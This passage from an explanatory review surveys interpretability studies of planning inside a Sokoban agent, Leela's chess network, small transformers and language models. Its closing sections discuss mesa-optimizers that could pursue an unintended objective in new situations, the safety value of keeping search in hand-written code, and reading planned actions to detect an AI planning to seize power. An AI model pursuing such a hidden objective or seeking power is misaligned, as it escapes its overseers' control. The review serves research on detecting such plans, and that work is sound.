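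This is better evidence of a choice between alternatives than the group had in 2024, when it had found neither simultaneous plans nor a mechanism for comparing them. But the network only compares the strength of a few directions at each square and doesn't add up a score for each complete route. A textbook search program compares whole routes by their recorded scores, so it can't join half of one route to half of another. The network can form such mixtures, and winner-takes-all has to remove them.

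The long-term channels do not take part in this competition. If they did, a push planned for later could lose to a different push planned for the same square now.

### Erasing a dead end

The preference for straight paths sometimes leads the network into a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues built a 20 × 20 level in which a path growing backward from the target reaches a fork and can continue upward or turn left. It continues upward, hits a wall, turns left, and hits another wall.

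At this wall, the activation in the box-right channel becomes strongly negative. The channel is box-right because a box would travel right along the path, even though the path grows to the left. The extension kernels copy activations along a path whatever their sign, so they can erase a path as well as lengthen it. The negative value spreads from the wall back towards the fork and weakens the upward branch until the network selects the left turn there. About four steps after the old branch hits the wall, the new branch has joined the path coming from the box, completing the route.

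To test this explanation, the researchers forced the activations near the final wall to be positive. The network then tried to connect the two paths through the wall instead of backtracking. The researchers also looked for similar events in 512 levels, selecting cases where a planned square lost more than half its activation in one step after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. A lower figure is expected in the short-term channels, where negative values also come from winner-takes-all and from rules that avoid getting boxes stuck. Because the researchers selected cases that already looked like backtracking, these percentages don't measure how often the network abandons a route in this way.

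*A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler kind of pruning, found in an earlier experiment from the same line of research. The network was trained on 9 × 9 mazes and applied to a 33 × 33 one. In pictures of its output after each iteration, negative values appear to spread from every dead end and stop at a junction, until only one way through is left. The mazes had exactly one path between any two places, so the network never had to choose between good routes. The Sokoban network instead starts erasing when a path it is building meets an obstacle, and it depends on winner-takes-all to bring out the alternative.

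The Sokoban network combines features of two kinds of search. A bidirectional search that explores every branch evenly keeps all the branches until it finds a solution, so it never needs to backtrack. A search that follows one branch at a time has to backtrack, and normally stores a list of the forks it has passed. The network grows many paths at once but soon favours some of them, and it can return to a fork without such a list because the kernels for turning continue to support the other branch.

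### Why short routes usually win

The path activations that record a plan also carry positive and negative values along a route, and where routes compete, the stronger direction survives. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore compare the activations to a value function, which is part of why they call the network a mesa-optimizer. The conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the more cautious phrase "sort of a value function".

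The caution is reasonable. A program can usually store one value for each plan or position, but the network has a separate activation for every square of a route in each layer. These activations affect one another through the extension kernels until they settle. Each activation also represents both whether a push belongs to the plan and how strongly the network favours it. Most importantly, the activations do not measure the length of a route, although the training reward penalises every step.

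The network still tends to choose short routes because it finishes them first. If a path grows by one square from each end at every update, a route of 7 squares is complete after about four updates and a route of 13 after about seven. Once a route is complete, its activations strengthen and winner-takes-all suppresses unfinished routes. Breadth-first search also finds short routes first, because it explores all positions one move away, then all positions two moves away, and so on. It is guaranteed to find the shortest route if all moves count equally, but the network is not, because straight segments grow more strongly than turns.

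Taufeeque and colleagues separated the effect of a route's length from the time needed to finish building it by writing two partly built routes into the network's memory. One route was 13 squares long and the other 7, but both had two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one, which reached the target with a stronger activation because it approached in a straight line. When they left three squares to complete on the long route and two on the short one, the network chose the short one. A preference for short routes alone would have made it choose the short route both times.

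The test used one artificial level, but its result helps explain why a similar agent studied by Bush and colleagues sometimes kept to its old route after they removed a wall and opened a shortcut. If a finished route suppresses the alternatives, a shorter one that becomes available later may never develop.

### Larger boards and other networks

The network trained only on 10 × 10 boards, including the outer wall. Its paths weaken with distance and, on a large board, fade after 10 to 15 squares, so the two ends of a long path may never meet. A textbook search might run out of time or memory on a long route, but its record of the route would not fade.

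Taufeeque and colleagues tried to fix this by strengthening the weights that maintain and update the network's activations. They first replaced the output network, which accepts only 10 × 10 boards, with a 135-parameter probe that chooses the action. Without further changes, the agent solved a zigzag level on boards of up to 15 × 15, and solved the level with the dead end at 20 × 20 but not at 30 × 30. Multiplying the weights by 1.2 let it solve the zigzag level at up to 25 × 25 and the dead-end level at up to 40 × 40. The main text of the conference version gives the factor for the 40 × 40 level as 1.4, but 1.2 is probably right, because the appendix gives 1.2 and reports that at 1.4 the plan gets caught in a loop and cannot backtrack.

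This result gives some support to the explanation, since the researchers predicted from the fading paths what kind of change would help. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the plan extension kernels, because they multiplied all the weights that pass activations within and between layers. Multiplying only the kernels of the path channels worked less well.

The first version of the paper analysed a single trained network. The main structures appear again in the four training runs added in the conference version, so they are unlikely to be an accident of one run. All of these networks share a design that gives every square its own memory and connects it to its neighbours. Growing a path square by square is a natural solution for such a network. A transformer might solve the same puzzles quite differently, because its attention heads, like Leela's, can connect distant squares in one layer.

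### What remains unexplained

Taufeeque and colleagues could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They are confident that these channels influence the action only through the short-term path channels, some of which predict the next action almost perfectly. Their claim is plausible, but the accurate predictions don't prove it, because a channel can predict an action well even if other channels also influence that action directly. The unlabelled channels also seem to contain information about the future. Reconstructing them from facts about the present board gives a correlation of 16%, and adding later moves raises this to 40%. They sometimes matter, particularly on difficult levels, and the researchers think they contain heuristics that strengthen or weaken certain paths.

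Several standard tools for finding mechanisms automatically did not help, including sparse autoencoders, which try to split activations into more interpretable features. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) gave groups of six AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the main question that Bush and colleagues had studied, but withheld the results and internet access. On average, the groups recovered 8.33 of 11 earlier findings. They did best on the probing results and did not discover that the network plans from both ends. The kernels directly support bidirectional planning, so the agents' failure to find it suggests that the pattern is easy to miss when working mainly with probes.

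The known mechanisms also do not explain how the network coordinates several boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, works on another, and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues do not know what triggers these switches. This is a large gap, because the order in which the agent moves the boxes often determines whether it can solve a level, and the path-building rules mostly concern one box at a time.

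Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle's shape also sometimes changes the network's plan without improving it. A textbook search that guarantees the shortest route might break a tie differently after such a change, but it would not choose a route longer than necessary. The network's choices evidently depend on heuristics that the researchers have not yet found, as well as on the parts that resemble search.

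## When internal planning appears and whether it amounts to pursuing a goal

The Sokoban network learned to plan with no search to imitate, while Leela's chess network learned to look ahead by predicting the results of a search. A network can therefore learn to plan without external search in training, though such search may encourage or hinder planning. Researchers know more about other conditions, such as training length and network design, because they can vary these while keeping the game the same.

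### Early in training

Taufeeque and colleagues tracked planning in their 2024 Sokoban agent by measuring how much it benefited from extra time. At each stage of training, they compared the share of levels it solved after eight thinking steps with the share after none. Most of the difference appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion training steps. It grew a little more until about 200 million steps, then held steady on hard levels and slowly shrank on medium ones. General skill took much longer to develop: the agent solved 47.9% of medium levels after 100 million steps and 76.6% at the end. The researchers suspect that the network develops better heuristics for when to take extra time, which leaves less for the forced steps to add, so the shrinking benefit on medium levels need not mean that planning fades.

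Bush and colleagues looked for the plan itself throughout early training. They saved a copy of their agent every million training steps for the first 50 million of 250 million, and trained new probes on each copy because the correct labels depend on what that copy goes on to do. Copies with a more accurate plan also gained more from five thinking steps on 1,000 medium-difficulty levels. The gain became reliable only once the plan in the last layer was fairly accurate, and the ability to improve a plan during thinking steps appeared at about the same time.

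This pattern fits an agent that uses its plan when it has time to think. But almost any two abilities that improve with training would correlate across these copies. A more competent agent may also be easier to predict, which would raise the probe's score by itself. The experiments that changed the agent's route by editing its plan are better evidence that the agent uses its plan.

### Smaller networks and networks without memory

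Both groups also trained designs other than DRC(3,3). In a DRC's name, the first number is how many layers it has and the second is how many times they run per action. The ResNets have no memory from one step to the next.

| Network | What probes found | Effect of thinking steps |
|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | Box routes in every layer | Better plan, more levels solved |
| DRC(1,9) | Box routes in its single layer | Better plan, 0.8% more medium levels solved |
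| DRC(9,1) | Box routes mainly in layers 6 to 8 | Better plan, 5.3% more medium levels solved |
| DRC(1,1) | Box routes, less accurate for distant pushes | Better plan, more levels solved |
| ResNet | Box routes that improve from layer to layer | None possible |

The ResNet results show that a network can represent a plan without memory. In the nine-block ResNet of Taufeeque and colleagues, a probe for box directions reached an F1 score of 84.5, close to the 86.4 for DRC(3,3). But the ResNet solved only 59.4% of medium levels, although it had more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3). Its plan also didn't improve during an episode, because the network has to recompute it at every step.

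Bush and colleagues trained a 24-block ResNet. Their probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the 10th block, and their probes for the agent's own path up to about the 16th. This suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how to walk to them. Adding vectors to edit the plan could redirect this agent too, though the researchers had to make the vectors four times as strong. They describe these results as preliminary.

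A network can form a plan with little computation. DRC(1,1), which has a single layer that runs once per action, forms a plan, improves it during extra thinking steps, and paces in circles as the larger DRC(3,3) does. Extra thinking steps let DRC(3,3) solve levels with longer solutions, but the additional levels that DRC(1,1) solves have solutions no longer than those of the levels it already solved.

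Performance depends on more than the number of layer runs. DRC(1,9) and DRC(9,1) both perform nine runs per action, but after 100 million training steps DRC(1,9) solved 84.9% of unseen levels and DRC(9,1) solved 94.2%. DRC(9,1) has nine different layers that can specialise, while DRC(1,9) reuses one layer for all nine runs.

All these networks preserve the layout of the board, and in Sokoban the effect of a push depends only on nearby squares. Bush and colleagues therefore trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, where the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. The probe for the agent's path that had worked in Sokoban found little. After some experimentation, they could decode which squares the agent would leave within the next 16 steps. In their conference slides, they describe this as planning forward over a varying horizon. A short plan would make sense in a game where the ghosts react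 to every step. But these results are very preliminary, and trying several labels makes it easier to find one that works by chance. Whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an environment less suited to it is still unknown.

### What a fixed number of layers allows

A feedforward network such as Leela's must finish its calculation within a fixed number of layers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) shows how this limit shapes the algorithm a network learns. It describes a small transformer trained to find the path from the root of a tree to a given leaf. The network works backward from the leaf. In each layer, an attention head finds the connection that leads to the current point and moves one level up the tree. If the path is too long for the available layers, the network also builds other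 pieces of it in parallel and joins them near the end.

Joining pieces can extend the reach of a network a great deal. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a transformer that performs depth-first search, which follows one branch at a time, and can look ahead

1 + 2^(k−3)

steps with k layers. Six layers give a horizon of 9 steps and seven give 17. The horizon can almost double with each layer if the layer joins two stretches of path that earlier layers have already worked out. The paper also proves that training can produce this network, provided that the training examples include suitable intermediate steps.

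For Leela's 15 layers, the formula would give a horizon of 4,097 steps, but Cruz found that the look-ahead in Leela's network fades around the 7th move. The formula doesn't carry over directly to chess, because the connections in a graph stay the same, while every chess move changes what the other pieces can do and the opponent also has a choice. Still, the large gap suggests that Leela's look-ahead depends on how well the network learned to use its layers during training, as well as on how many it has.

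Recurrence helps in two ways. First, it allows more computation without adding parameters. Five thinking steps give DRC(3,3) 45 more layer runs, and its memory keeps the unfinished plan in the meantime. Second, it lets the network reuse what it has learned. The Sokoban network can extend a path by applying the same kernel repeatedly, whereas a feedforward network has to learn a similar operation separately in each layer that needs it. A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues suggested this as a reason why DeepMind's chess network gains little from having more than about eight layers, and proposed making the layers share weights. Leela gets extra computation from external search, which runs the network on many positions.

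A network may also learn no step-by-step procedure even when a simple one exists. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2025) examined how language models add, subtract, multiply and divide. It found that their correct answers come from the combined effect of many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers, rather than from a general method such as adding column by column and carrying. For 47 + 36, one neuron might favour answers between 80 and 90 and another answers that end in 3. Together they would favour 83 without either one computing the sum.

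Brinkmann's transformer and these language models both mostly give correct answers to problems that have a known algorithm, but only Brinkmann's transformer has learned something close to the algorithm. This is another reason not to infer look-ahead from Leela's strength alone. Bush and colleagues also point out that path-finding in a tree is much simpler than planning in Sokoban. A tree has only one path to each leaf, so the transformer never has to choose between good alternatives.

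### Planning in language models

Recent work on language models suggests that planning also depends on model size. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that a language model writing a rhyming couplet can represent a line's last word before writing the words that lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, reproduced this kind of planning in Qwen3, a family of open models, and argue that it emerges as models grow.

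*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) also replicated the rhyming result on open models. Edits along directions in a model's running vector could change the facts it recalled but not the rhymes it planned. The planning depended on sparser features and on how attention moved information. A similar problem could explain why subtracting a probe's direction from Leela's activations gave no clear result, so that result is not evidence that Leela's network lacks a plan.

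### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have trained the same network with and without search targets and then compared the planning inside the two versions. Comparing Leela with the Sokoban agent can't replace this experiment, because the two systems differ in game, size, design and training signal.

There is reason to expect search targets to teach a network to look ahead. A sacrifice receives many visits in the search because of the moves that follow it, so a network trained to predict those visits benefits from representing those moves. A reward at the end of the game contains much less information about why a move was good.

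The opposite expectation is that external search makes planning inside the network unnecessary. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", argues similarly that the more optimization designers build into a system, the less the learned part gains from doing its own. If a search will examine the consequences of every promising move, the network might do better to use its parameters for good priors and evaluations.

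This second expectation fits AlphaZero's training less well than it first seems to. The policy loss compares the search's result with the probabilities the network gives before any search, so leaving a combination for the search to find doesn't reduce the loss. Search could more plausibly relieve the network of finding combinations where training rewards the joint result of network and search, or where developers choose between networks by how well they play with search.

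Several experiments come close to the missing comparison but measure only performance. Schrittwieser and colleagues retrained MuZero's network on the Atari game Ms. Pacman using Q-learning, a model-free method, without search. The network learned more slowly and reached a much lower final score. They also found that MuZero learned an effective policy from searches of only six simulations per move, fewer than the number of available actions. This supports Hamrick and colleagues' finding that shallow searches can be enough to learn from.

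*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) compares a chess model designed to search implicitly with one policy that predicts only the next move and another that uses MCTS. The comparison can't isolate the effect of search targets because the models differ in more than their use of search. Monroe and colleagues kept the student network's design the same and varied the network that guided the search used to produce its training games. The resulting chess networks were almost equally strong, which suggests that the quality of the search results matters more than the network that guided the search.

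In the closest experiment, *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained AlphaZero-style programs on 9 × 9 Gomoku and 19 × 19 Go. They gave some of the programs a hand-written helper that directs the first move of the search towards urgent tactical moves, such as blocking four in a row. The helper is never an input to the network, so the network can learn from it only through the search results and the games that follow. They then tested the programs with and without the helper on positions that require a particular defence. The table shows how often the programs found such a defence, for the version of the helper that restricts the search to urgent moves.

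| | Trained without helper | Trained with helper |
|---|---|---|
| Gomoku, helper off in test | 13.8% | 26.3% |
| Gomoku, helper on in test | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Go, helper off in test | 0.6% | 33.8% |
| Go, helper on in test | 99.4% | 99.6% |

The networks therefore learned part of what the helper did, even though the helper was always available during training. This counts against the simplest form of the relief argument. But most of the skill disappeared when the researchers switched the helper off, and what remained depended heavily on familiar shapes. In a separate test on one Gomoku training run, the network trained with the helper found 17.3% of the defences in familiar shapes and 4.5% in unfamiliar ones. The network trained without it found 0% and 3.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the network trained with the helper had learned a set of patterns rather than a general rule.

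All the programs in this study still used a small search of 32 simulations in both training and testing, so the experiment compares two kinds of search rather than comparing search with no search. The Go programs were also very weak, having trained on only about 1,300 games. Li and colleagues measured only behaviour, so a network that had learned some look-ahead could have produced the same results.

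Researchers may already be able to make part of the missing comparison. Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned to imitate search and trained it further through self-play without search, using only game results as rewards. They argue that imitating search prepares a network poorly for playing without it, because neither the targets nor the positions come from the network's own play. Researchers could run the patching tests before and after this further training to see whether look-ahead grows when no search corrects the network's mistakes. They would still need a network trained without search from the start to find out whether look-ahead would have formed without imitating search.

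### Keeping the search outside

Some people might hope to make AI systems safer by leaving the planning to hand-written code and using the network only to propose and judge moves. The argument rests on three claims:

1. If the code looks ahead, the network will not learn to.
2. The system's goal is in the code, where people can read and change it.
3. The code examines the consequences of each proposal, so it will catch the bad ones.

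If all three held, the network would be a mere proposer of moves, with no plans or aims that its designers could miss.

Training with an external search did not stop Leela's network from learning to look ahead. The network represents its own later moves, and its choice of move depends on those representations. The Sokoban agent also plans internally, without an external search. External search might still reduce how much planning a network learns, but showing that would require comparing similar networks trained with and without it, and that comparison is missing.

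The second claim is partly true. AlphaZero's rules define a win, and anyone with its search code can read it line by line. But most searches stop long before the end of the game, so the code maximises the value network's prediction of the result. If the network learned to overvalue safe positions, the search would favour them without any change in the code. In MuZero, the network also predicts the rewards and the next states. The hand-written code specifies how to combine these predictions but contains no independent information about the game.

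Sandmann and colleagues found that search restores the right move in nearly all of the forgotten puzzles, which supports the third claim. But the search relies on the value network to identify the win, so one part of the network is being used to check another.

The check is weaker in MuZero because He and colleagues found that its learned model is unreliable for unfamiliar play. Even where guided search in that model improved on the policy, it did so by much less than search in the real environment. To correct the network's mistakes, the search would need accurate predictions for actions that the network seldom takes.

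An external search still has some safety advantages even if the network also plans internally. People can record which lines the search examined, limit how many it examines, and replace the rule it uses to choose. But they have to treat the network's proposals and evaluations as possible products of planning, instead of assuming that all the planning happens in the search code.

### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

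Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that arises through training. Leela's MCTS is an optimizer in this sense, but it is not a mesa-optimizer because people wrote it. Training selects for good behaviour on the training examples, and the worry is that a mesa-optimizer could behave well on them while its objective differs from the one its designers intended. In new circumstances, it might then pursue the wrong objective competently.

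Taufeeque and colleagues say in their conference paper that their Sokoban agent settles whether mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They cite as evidence the process that builds and prunes its plans, and the path activations that they compare to a value function. These activations don't reflect route length, although the training reward penalises every step. They regard this difference as harmless, but it is a small example of a network performing well on its training objective without representing it accurately.

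The agent meets the first half of the definition reasonably well, since it can develop two routes for a box and suppress one of them. Whether it has an explicitly represented objective, as the second half requires, is more doubtful. Its preference for getting boxes onto targets is spread over the kernels that start paths at targets, extend them and stop them at walls. If someone moves a target on the board, the agent makes a new plan, but its objective is still to get boxes onto targets. Making it push boxes into corners instead would probably require changing many of these kernels. Whether this counts as an explicitly represented objective depends on how strictly one reads the definition, but the term "mesa-optimizer" suggests a cleaner separation between goal and search than anyone has found in the agent.

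In the post presenting the chess paper, Jenner calls the results interesting scientifically but "only mildly useful for AI safety". He argues that the usual concern is about general-purpose search with a compact objective that someone could replace with another, and he thinks it quite unlikely that Leela's network contains this kind of search. Any search in the network would be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics, and it could work even if no part of the network represented the aim of winning.

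One commenter thought Jenner was underrating the work. If researchers could read the future actions that justify an AI system's present ones, they might detect that it was planning to seize power, even if it had no explicit objective. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post implied, but said the method might not carry over from chess. Chess particularly favours look-ahead, and its states and moves are simple and fully known. Researchers can also use strong engines to find the line the network should be considering. With a system acting in the real world, they might not have a single example where they knew the true reason for an action.

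Jenner disagrees with Taufeeque's group more about the standard than about the evidence. A Sokoban agent that builds, revises and follows plans is useful for testing methods that look for plans, even if it doesn't meet the strict definition. It is much less useful for learning how to find a hidden objective, because its objective is simple and the researchers knew it in advance.

### Goals beyond the game

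Planning within a game also doesn't imply that a network has goals outside it. The future actions that researchers have found in these networks are chess moves and, in Sokoban, the agent's steps and box pushes. The version of Leela's network that Jenner and colleagues studied receives only the current position and keeps nothing from one move to the next, so it could not pursue a project over several games. The Sokoban agent does have a memory, but its pacing in circles, which may look like an attempt to acquire resources for itself, gives it only a few more steps of computation on the current level. Training rewards the pacing because it helps the agent solve that level.

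A goal beyond the game would require the network to represent something outside the board, such as its developers or its own future training, and to choose moves for their effect on it. None of the experiments on Leela, MuZero or the Sokoban agent tested for this, and the networks' inputs contain almost nothing from which to learn it. Systems that train on text and act in the world have much richer inputs, so the absence of such goals in board-game networks is weak evidence that those systems lack them.

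Even Leela's goal within the game is hard to identify. When asked about detecting dangerous plans, Jenner raised the simpler problem of determining whether Leela is really trying to win or pursuing some other objective that usually goes along with winning. He did not think his team could tell from its results. For example, when the network turns down a winning sacrifice for a quiet move in one of the forgotten puzzles, it might be aiming to keep its king safe, or just following a habit that helps it win in most other positions.
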